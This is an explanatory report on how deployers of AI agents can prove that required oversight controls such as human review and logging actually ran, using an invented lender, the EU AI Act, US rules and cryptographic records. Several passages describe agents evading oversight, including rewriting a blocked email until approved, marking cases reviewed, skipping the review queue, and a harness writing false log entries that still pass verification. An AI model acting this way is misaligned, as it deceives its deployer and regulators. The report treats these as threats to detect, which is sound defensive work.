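# Proving That Required Oversight Controls Ran in Deployed AI Systems

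## What the evidence has to show

An oversight control is a safeguard that operates while an AI system is running. It can be a log of what the system does, a policy check that stops certain actions, or a person who reviews a decision before it takes effect. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require such controls for some uses of AI, and many companies adopt them voluntarily. Part of the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority (unlike the provider, which develops it and puts it on the market).

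A control can run without leaving proof that it ran, and a regulator or auditor usually arrives after the event and works from whatever records survive. These records matter more with AI agents, which can use software tools to send emails, make payments or delete files on their own, often with nobody watching. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the harness, the code that drives the agent, wrote the record. An outsider therefore has nothing to check the record against.

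### An invented lender

This report uses an invented example from here on. A lender's AI agent handles 40,000 credit applications a month. It reads the applicant's documents, queries a credit bureau, decides and drafts the letter. Approvals go out immediately. Refusals, about 9,000 a month, wait in a queue because the lender requires a person to review each one before the letter is sent. Human review is the control, and the 9,000 refusals are the in-scope actions, meaning those on which the control must run.

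A regulator writes to ask whether the lender kept its rule in March. The compliance officer has three things to hand: the written policy, a screenshot of the agent's settings with human review switched on, and a log of 9,000 entries, each with the status "reviewed". It looks like a complete answer. But the regulator's question has at least five questions inside it:

1. Did the lender configure the review step?
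2. Did a review take place on this particular refusal, say the one that went to a certain applicant on 12 March?
3. Did a review take place on every refusal in March?
4. Have the records stayed unchanged since the lender's systems wrote them?
5. Did the reviews work well, so that wrong refusals got caught?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to any other is no. The lender may have configured the queue correctly and still have sent 60 letters that bypassed it on a Sunday when it was down. Its reviewers may have reviewed all 9,000 refusals and agreed with every one.

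Financial auditors have long used a similar distinction. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a public company's internal controls over financial reporting, separates a control's design from its operation. Design concerns whether the control would do its job if people operated it as prescribed. Operation concerns whether it runs as designed and whether the person running it has the authority and competence to do so. *AS 2201* also notes that showing a control has failed generally takes less evidence than showing it works. This imbalance is severe when a rule applies to every case, because one applicant with an unreviewed refusal letter can disprove the lender's claim, while 8,999 good reviews are not enough to prove it. *AS 2201* allows a control to have some deviations and still count as effective, so the lender also has less room for error than a finance department would.

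### What the policy, the screenshot and the log can settle

The policy document shows what the lender meant to do and gives the regulator a standard to hold it to. But it does not answer any of the five questions, including whether anyone ever switched on the review step.

The screenshot does settle that for the moment it was taken, but it doesn't show what happened to any particular letter. Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor who has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step, has to call the claim undecidable for March because settings don't record emails.

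Auditors would put little weight on the compliance officer's assurance that the setting stayed on all month. Under the PCAOB standard, asking people about a control is never enough on its own to conclude that the control is effective. The standard ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people about it, watching it operate, inspecting documents, and re-performing it.

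So the argument has to rest mostly on the log. The US standards agency NIST defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks. An entry in the lender's log might give an application number, the decision, a reviewer's user name and the time the letter went out. Such an entry is evidence about a single refusal if it has the right fields. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that if the log format omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. Suppose the lender's log has the date of each review but not the hour. If a letter went out on the day of its review, nobody can tell from the log which came first, and the rule depends on that order.

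In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a plain action log cannot show whether a human was able to intervene, since that depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action and enough time to do so. A fuller record would help. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right and says the record should include who approved the action, their authority, the information they relied on, what they decided, when they decided it, and what they changed.

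The evidence also has to show what happened before the final entry. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose email fails a policy check, and which then rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If only the last step is recorded, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one that got around the policy. Similarly, the lender's agent could resubmit an overturned refusal to one reviewer after another until somebody accepted it, and the log would show only that a reviewer had approved the refusal.

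An ordinary log cannot show that *every* refusal had a review, even with more fields. A letter that bypassed the queue may have left no entry at all, and no field in the 9,000 existing entries would reveal it. The log would also have to be complete, meaning that every in-scope action has a record. Records can be incomplete without anyone meaning harm. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, exactly as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its own rejection. For this reason and a similar one, 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests left records with tool calls missing. Each of those records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

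The log also doesn't show whether the reviews did any good. Brown (2026) argues in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* that proving a guardrail works takes more than proving it is in place, and requires structured tests, including hostile ones. Brown runs a company that sells such assurance and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right. If the lender's reviewers uphold 99.8% of refusals, the agent may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without examining them. The log entries would look the same in both cases. To find out, someone would have to plant known errors in the queue or re-examine a sample of cases.

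### Hashes and signatures

Finally, the evidence has to show that the records have stayed unchanged, a property auditors call integrity. An ordinary log is a file or a database table, and an administrator can usually edit it without leaving a trace. Two cryptographic tools help with this problem.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives an entirely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file that matches a given hash. If the review record includes the hash of the draft letter, and the mail system computes the hash of the letter it sends, a match shows that the reviewer's approval applies to the letter that was sent. Hashes can also link log entries. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so an edit to entry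 500 is detectable because its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 501.

A signer computes a digital signature from a document with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this document. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale from no protection, through append-only and then hash-chained logs, to signed logs, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced them. Few agent systems rank high on this scale, and only two of the existing approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

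A hash chain or a signature can reveal changes made to a record after it was written, but it can't show that the record was accurate in the first place. Dai and colleagues gave a harness a hash chain over its own record and then made it write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply the model had given, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The protection against later changes also depends on who holds the keys. A lender that controls both the log and the signing key can rewrite all of March's entries and sign them again without detection, unless an outside party already holds a checkpoint, which is a signed summary of the log as it stood at an earlier moment.

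### Three things called attestation

Suppliers of compliance tools often offer "attestation" as the remedy, and the word has at least three uses that matter here.

The oldest form of evidence is a person's signed statement. The lender's head of operations might sign a page declaring that staff reviewed every refusal in March. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), from the HUD Office of Inspector General, shows how badly such statements can fail. The US housing department's auditors examined five large mortgage servicers. Employees there had sworn, in affidavits for the courts, to personal knowledge of borrowers' debts. A team leader at one servicer, Ally, testified to signing 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without reviewing the files. That is one every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day, and one person at that pace could sign off all of the invented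 lender's refusals. At three of the servicers, notaries routinely certified signatures they had not witnessed. The affidavit signatures were real, so digital versions of them would have passed verification.

Attestation has a different meaning in computer security, where it is a statement, signed by a chip or its firmware, that identifies the code the machine loaded into a protected area. For the lender, this could establish that the approved version of the review software, the one that holds back letters until a reviewer acts, was on the server. It would not establish whether any given letter passed through that software.

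The newest use of "attestation" is for a receipt, a signed record that a control reached a stated decision on a particular action. Glacis' *AI attestation, explained* distinguishes receipts from hardware attestation and from attestation of how software was built. Glacis sells a product that issues receipts, so its argument that they are needed calls for some caution, but the distinction holds. Each receipt covers one refusal. A set of 9,000 receipts has the same weakness as a log of 9,000 entries, because neither would include a letter that never reached the control.

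### Who might be at fault

How much any of this evidence is worth depends on what went wrong, and on who would have wanted or allowed it to.

When reviews or records are missing, the most common cause is probably a careless deployer. For example, a lender's software update might route joint applications around the review queue, or a full disk might lose four hours of log entries. The lender is not lying and would want to know about the fault. It can often find the fault by comparing its own records. A clerk could notice, for instance, that the mail system lists 9,060 letters while the queue lists 9,000 reviews. Elaborate cryptography adds little in these cases because nobody has forged anything.

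An outside intruder calls for almost the opposite approach. Someone with a stolen password might get into the lender's systems, alter some decisions and then edit the log to hide the changes. The original entries were true, so sealing them when they are written is the right defence, as long as the intruder cannot reach the key and a copy is kept elsewhere in case the log is deleted. Careful reading is a poor substitute for sealing. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 agent records and showed them to human annotators, with three annotators checking each record. By majority vote, the annotators flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

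An AI agent told to clear a backlog might itself mark cases as reviewed if it has write access to the review field, or it might find a way to send letters that skips the queue. Whether the cause is a bug or something closer to intent, the lender is deceived along with the regulator, and any record the agent can write is suspect. In Zhao's constructed case, the agent's own chat interface logged a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission on file for it. The server's record takes precedence because the agent cannot write to it. For this kind of failure, the independent record can be kept inside the same company. Zhao counts the agent and the team running it as the party under audit, and accepts a mail gateway run by another team as an outside source of evidence.

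That arrangement stops working if the company as a whole wants to hide the gap. A deployer that conceals failures can also instruct the mail team, and it controls the keys, the clocks and the staff who answer the auditor's questions. The compliance industry already faces accusations of this kind. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer deepdelver alleged that the compliance start-up Delve gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. The founders deny it and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context (The Tech, 2026).

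The mortgage cases are better established. The housing department's auditors faced restricted interviews, incomplete records and delays. They based their findings on the signing of affidavits on sworn testimony, interviews and statements from the companies' lawyers, and worked with the Justice Department to issue 54 formal demands compelling people to testify. If a lender were determined to hide refusals that nobody had reviewed, a regulator would likewise need evidence that the lender did not control, such as a postal contractor's count of letters or the letters that applicants kept.

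## Find out which records the law requires

The lender's review of refusals began as its own rule, but a regulator enforces a statute, which may require less than the lender promised, or different records. So the compliance officer needs a list of the duties that apply and what each one requires. Some require only that a system be able to keep logs. Others require a stored record, or a procedure with competent staff. A few come close to requiring evidence that a control ran on a particular action.

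The first law to check is the EU's AI Act, whose logging and oversight duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, so it covers the lender's agent. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and covers AI that is a product regulated under those laws or a safety component of one.

If the lender bought its agent, the seller is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender's own engineers built the agent and put it into service under the lender's name, the lender is both and has the provider's duties too.

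### The dates, and the systems that may escape them

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved their start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For Annex I products, they now start on 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' notice *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

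The Omnibus did not change the wording of the main duties in Articles 12, 14, 19, 21 and 26, but it rewrote the rule on systems already in use. If a system went on the market or into service before its start date for the high-risk duties, those duties apply to its provider and deployer only after a significant change to its design. According to the recitals, once a single unit of a given type and model is lawfully in use, later units of the same design share the exemption.

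A lender that deployed its agent in November 2027 and never significantly changed the design would therefore have no duties under Article 26. Few agents go unchanged for long, since their owners swap models and rewrite instructions, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change. A lender that wants to rely on the exemption would need dated records of every version it ran. Public authorities, and providers of systems intended for them, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

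The Commission may limit the logging and oversight requirements for regulated products where product law already protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's main rules, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements, including log retention, into the machinery regulation.

### What the provider has to build

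According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. These are events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. It doesn't mention a reviewer, the time of a review or the letter that followed, so a provider could argue that a log of decisions and software updates is enough. The lender's best counter-argument rests on the third purpose, because the lender can hardly monitor an agent whose refusals must wait for a person's review if the log omits the reviewer.

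The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These systems must at least be able to log when each use began and ended, which reference database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

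Except for biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to review each decision. The lender's agent could in principle send all 9,000 refusals unreviewed and still comply, provided its overseers had a working override and stop button and those measures were proportionate to the risk. But deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so if those instructions require a person to confirm every refusal, the lender's voluntary rule becomes a legal requirement. The compliance officer should therefore read the instructions before the statute.

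Once a system is on the market, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Omnibus dropped a binding template for this plan. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

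### What falls on the lender

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The lender must use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months.

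The Omnibus loosened Article 4 of the Act, which covers staff training in general. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26 still requires overseers to have the necessary competence, so an attendance sheet from a training day could satisfy Article 4 without showing that the lender meets Article 26.

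If the lender is a financial institution subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law, complying with those rules fulfills its general duty to monitor the system, and it keeps the logs with the documentation that financial law requires. Complying with those rules does not fulfill the duty to assign competent overseers.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms tend to offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It asks instead for the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. IAPP also observes that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot prove that it covers the particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

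### Logs "under their control"

Providers must also retain logs. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, gives the same six-month minimum as Article 26. Under both articles, each party must keep logs only to the extent that it controls them.

Neither article defines "control", but on an ordinary reading it depends on where the software runs. If the provider hosts the agent and the lender uses it through a browser, the provider holds the logs and the lender has only what it can export. If the lender runs the agent on its own servers, the provider may hold nothing. The company that supplies the underlying language model may have a third set of logs, with the full text of every request, that neither the provider nor the lender can access. Article 26 doesn't expressly oblige the lender to obtain copies of logs it doesn't control.

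A second limit is that the retention duty covers only logs that *the high-risk AI system* generates automatically. Suppose the lender's refusals wait in an ordinary case-management tool and a separate mail gateway sends the letters. The records of the review and the sending, on which the answer about March depends most, then come from other software. Read literally, the six-month rule would not cover them.

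A contract can close most of this gap. The lender can require the provider to deliver a copy of the logs each day and to keep its own copy for an agreed period. The lender can itself put the review queue and the mail gateway on the same retention schedule. The Act requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but that agreement is meant to help the provider comply, so the lender shouldn't rely on it.

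### Who can ask for the records

The European Commission's *Article 74* normally makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for a regulated lender, though a member state can choose another body. Most of the express powers over AI records apply to the provider. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider to give the authority access to the automatic logs on a reasoned request, but only as far as the provider controls them. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data. The authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other testing or found it insufficient.

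The authority relies on the lender's duty to cooperate under Article 26 and on general powers from EU product law, which Article 74 extends to deployers such as the lender. An equality body that suspected biased refusals could also obtain AI Act documentation. Since the Omnibus, it requests this documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the lender where necessary. The equality body keeps any separate powers it has to ask the lender directly.

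Some providers answer to the EU's AI Office instead of a national supervisor. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can order a company it supervises to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. But it supervises deployers only when they belong to the same undertaking as the provider, so a lender that buys an agent from an AI company remains under its national supervisor.

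*Chapter XII Penalties*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the fines. A deployer that breaches Article 26, or a provider that breaches its main obligations, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can cost up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The higher figure is the limit in each case, except for small and medium-sized companies, where the lower one applies. A lender with a turnover of €800 million could therefore be fined up to €24 million for the breach and €8 million for giving the authority incorrect information.

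The fine for misleading information may apply even if no provision of the Act required the reviews. If the lender replies that staff reviewed all 9,000 refusals, and 60 letters turn out to have bypassed the queue, it may be liable for the incorrect reply. A lender that has never looked for missing reviews would do better to reply that it has 9,000 review records and has not yet checked them against the letters sent.

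### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The Commission has asked Europe's standards bodies to write them, and a system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the parts of the Act the standard covers.

Two standards deal with logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European standard connects it to the Act. Neither was final when Smith reported on them on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, with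 a supporting information model, for use alongside a risk management system.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows Article 12 closely. Its table of contents lists clauses on events that point to hazards, suggest a substantial modification, support monitoring after sale, or help the deployer monitor the system. Another clause covers continual reassessment of which events to log, so a provider that never revisits the log format it set at launch will probably fall short. The clauses on storage, retention, log protection and privacy are all on one page. The only heading about human reviewers is in the part on remote biometric identification.

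The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which again means providers. A lender buying an agent can cite the standard when asking the seller which events the system logs and how it protects those logs. The standard probably won't cover how a deployer shows that no refusal skipped the queue, since none of the headings concerns completeness.

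### What US rules ask for now

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, binds lenders whether or not AI makes their credit decisions. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

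That last point is a problem for an AI agent that decides first and drafts the letter afterwards, because a language model can write a plausible reason, such as a short employment history, whether or not that reason influenced the decision. To defend the letter, the lender needs a record from the time of the decision that shows which inputs the agent used. Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months in consumer cases, more than four times the AI Act's minimum. But it doesn't require a person to review anything, so in the US the lender's review queue is voluntary unless another rule or agreement requires it.

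Brokers have a stronger duty. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokerage firms under federal oversight, warned in its 2026 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that long chains of automated steps are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, where to place a human in the loop and how to restrict what the agent can do. The report states that it creates no new legal requirements.

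FINRA's existing supervision rule, Rule 3110, is binding. When the report came out in December 2025, the rule required firms to have procedures for a qualified supervisor to review their transactions, with written evidence of the review. For client correspondence and internal messages, the evidence must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on significant problems. Merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. Emails that an AI agent sends to a broker's clients are client correspondence. But firms may choose which messages to review based on risk, so a firm can have complete evidence for the messages it reviewed even if nobody read many of the others.

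Other AI laws contain shorter versions of the same duties. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies loan screening as a "high-impact" use. Companies responsible for such systems must arrange human supervision and keep documents showing the safety measures they took. Since October 2025, California's employment rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

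### Keeping records and deleting them

An auditor would like the lender to keep everything, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, and limits how long an organisation may keep it in identifiable form. The AI Act does not override these limits. Its Articles 19 and 26 both set the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, and name data protection law as a possible source of exceptions.

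Much of the conflict comes from logging the wrong things. The lender's agent reads bank statements that may reveal an illness, a religion or a divorce. If the lender copied whole documents into the log, it would have to keep these details for as long as it kept the log. An entry with the application number, the decision, the reviewer, the times and the hash of the letter would show the order of events while exposing far less personal information. The lender could then delete the documents when their own retention period ends and keep the entry longer.

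However, a hash can confirm that a letter is the one the reviewer approved only while somebody still has the letter. If the lender has deleted its copy, the applicant's may be the only one left. The shorter entry also remains personal data as long as the lender can link it to an applicant, and the reviewer's name and timings are personal data about an employee. So the lender still needs a stated reason for each retention period, such as the deadline for an applicant to bring a claim.

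Bias testing makes this problem harder. Suppose the lender wants to know whether reviewers overturn refusals less often for one ethnic group. The Omnibus added an Article 4a that lets deployers process such sensitive data for this purpose when strictly necessary. They must record why the processing was necessary, keep other parties from accessing the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. On their face, the access and deletion rules would stop an outside auditor from re-running the test on the original data. The lender would have to preserve the method, the results and the record of who had access, and the auditor would have to judge the test from those.

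### Which rules require proof that a control ran

In the earlier example, 60 letters went out while the queue was down. The table shows how each of the main rules would apply to them if the provider's instructions don't mention case-by-case review.

| Rule | Who it binds | What it demands | Could the 60 letters go out without breaching it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | A capability to log relevant events | Yes |
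| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | A design that people can oversee | Yes, except in remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Logs kept for six months, if under its control | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, monitoring and kept logs | Probably, if the lender was monitoring and responded |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | A monitoring system and plan | Yes |
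| Regulation B | US lender | Accurate reasons, notice and kept records | Yes, if the stated reasons were accurate |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US broker | Review procedures and written evidence of reviews | Not if the firm's procedures required those reviews |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring proof that a control ran in its rules on biometric identification. Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and Article 12 requires a log that can identify them. But the minimum fields for the log don't include the time of each verification, so it could name both people without showing that they checked the match before anyone acted on it. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

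Article 26 has a stricter rule for police who run biometric searches on recorded material to find a particular suspect. They generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, and must document each use in the police file. This makes their records easier to check than any the lender must keep under the Act, because the authorising body will normally have its own record of each request. An inspector can compare those records with the police files and look for searches that appear in only one.

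For the lender itself, the strongest duty of proof in Europe may already be in force under the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, which can include refusals of credit. If the lender argues that the restriction doesn't apply because a person decides every refusal, that argument holds only if the reviews took place and had some influence on the outcome. Article 24 requires an organisation to be able to *demonstrate* that its processing complies. The lender would then have to show that somebody reviewed the refusal sent on 12 March, and do the same for each of the 60 letters, for which it has no review to show.

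## Turn the duty into a claim that records can settle

The lender requires a person to review every refusal. Two auditors could check the same records and reach different conclusions about whether this happened. They might disagree about whether an offer of a smaller loan counts as a refusal. One might accept evidence that a reviewer opened the file, while the other looks for a recorded decision. If the agent refused an application on 31 March and the letter went out on 2 April, they could count the refusal in either month.

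Public claims about AI often have this problem. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 claims that twelve AI developers had published about their models, using only the information released alongside them. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and missing access to the material behind the claim. These claims were mostly about model performance, while the lender's is about a control, but the lender can still fix ambiguous wording before anyone checks the logs.

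### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent *auditable* when whoever makes it has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, meaning what the records would have to show for each possible verdict

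The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition because it is not tied to a policy, a period or records. Zhao adapted the definition from assurance engagements, in which an accountant checks an organisation's statement against agreed criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for these engagements, the accountant considers before accepting the job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained.

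Settling these details before the lender looks at its logs prevents it from choosing a definition of "review" to fit them. The claim should name the people and systems that could have written or changed a record, because the record is only as trustworthy as they are.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, would also state which threat each piece of evidence addresses, the assumptions it rests on, and what it doesn't establish. In Brömme's example, a signed approval record whose hash is held outside the system addresses the threat that somebody later denies or alters the approval. It rests on the assumptions that the approver's key was valid and that the logging was working. It doesn't establish that the approver was entitled to approve anything. The assumptions are the most useful addition because an auditor can test them once they're written down.

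### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every in-scope action complied with a policy:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one in-scope action broke the policy.
- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records captured every in-scope action, and each one complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds. The auditor must then name the record that is missing.

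One proved exception is enough to contradict the claim because no later evidence can undo it. Supporting the claim is much harder, since an unrecorded refusal could have broken the rule. Zhao proves that records written only by the audited party can therefore never support such a claim.

Violating an oversight control usually means that something did not happen, which makes it harder to use records to contradict a claim that the control ran. A missing review entry proves a violation only if the review log is complete for the whole period in which the review could have happened. Otherwise, the reviewer may have done the review and the system may have lost the entry.

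A deployer could be tempted to lose a log that would contradict its claim, since "undecidable" sounds better than "contradicted". Zhao has the auditor report a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but does not say who should bear the uncertainty when the records cannot settle a claim. Under the GDPR, the lender probably bears it, because a lender whose claim is undecidable has not demonstrated that it complies.

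### An email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao works through the verdicts using the constructed case from earlier in this report, in which a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends.

The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues and records. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent, and the grant must specify the recipient and the hash of the attachment. This claim is narrower than what the firm said, because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

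There are three records. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs the deliveries.

In **State A**, only the settings are available. They contain no emails, so they can't settle the March claim. They do show that the agent can email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer.

In **State B**, three records match. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the email to the same recipient with the same attachment hash. This email complied, but the March claim is unsupported until the auditor has matched every other delivery the same way.

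**In State C, the log is complete and contains no grant.** The email sent to a press address is in this state. It has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant on the server. Because the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued a grant, the email broke P-7 and contradicts the March claim.

**State D: no grant in an incomplete log.** Here too the agent's log lists no grant for an email. But the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration, so a grant may have existed. The agent's entry also lacks the identifier that would link it to entries elsewhere. The verdict on this email is undecidable, so reporting a violation would be a mistake.

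In **State E**, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth. People at the firm can use the same account, so the agent may not have sent that email, in which case the claim doesn't cover it. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. The firm could prevent this by having the gateway record which program sends each email.

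C and D differ in whether a server log survived, and the agent may have acted the same way in both. A firm that wants clear verdicts therefore has to take at least as much care of the records where an approval *should* appear as of the agent's own log.

Nobody has yet shown that auditors reach better verdicts with this method. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often the method gives the right answer and how often it wrongly finds a violation. The method also works poorly for rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because log fields alone can't show whether a sentence could identify someone.

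### Does the record contain the legal question?

A decision rule can fail because the records don't contain the facts that the law turns on. Janssen proposed a criterion for this in July 2026. It applies to yes-or-no questions about particular events, and holds that a record can answer one only if it has two features. It must label the events by legal category, and it must contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority, what was derived from what, or whether a permission was still valid. Janssen applies this to four questions:

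- *Did protected data leave the controlled environment?* A plain log may show that the agent sent something. The record also needs a label for the type of data and one for whether the channel led outside.
- *Was a person able to intervene?* As noted earlier, this depends on who had authority to stop the action and whether they had enough time.
- *Did an information barrier hold?* Suppose one agent reads confidential deal documents and another messages a trading desk. Both are allowed to do so. The record must show whether anything in the message came from the documents.
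- *Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it?* The record must show that somebody had granted the authority, that it covered this action, and that nobody had revoked it by then.

For the lender, the most important requirements are that the review came before the letter and that the reviewer had authority at that time to overturn the refusal. The criterion does not cover whether the refusals were fair, because fairness is a property of many decisions taken together.

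Much of this restates the earlier point that a log can't show whether a rule was followed if it lacks a field the rule depends on. Also, not every question requires both features. In Janssen's own breakdown, the question about protected data needs only labels. The criterion is more useful as a checklist for designing a log than as a new finding about logs.

Janssen has planned an experiment that could show whether the criterion matters in practice. Three panels of practitioners would answer the four questions about the same cases, and they could also answer "cannot determine". The first panel would get a plain action log, the second would get the log and the links between events, and the third would get the log, the links and the legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on the relational questions, the criterion would be wrong or trivial. Recruitment was still pending in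 the July version, and Janssen does not appear to have published results since.

Labels may help, but software that assigns them makes mistakes. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor that labels each of an agent's actions by the personal data involved and the purpose, then blocks actions that break GDPR rules. With perfect labels, it stopped every violation in tests on four agents. Randomly removing 10% of the data labels made it miss up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. Adding wrong labels at the same rate made it raise false alarms on up to 16% of harmless conversations.

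The monitor counts a customer's consent only when the application's consent system records it, not when the customer tells the agent that they agreed yesterday. Likewise, the lender's review system should record each review when it happens, and nobody should infer a review later from an agent's remark that the case "has been checked".

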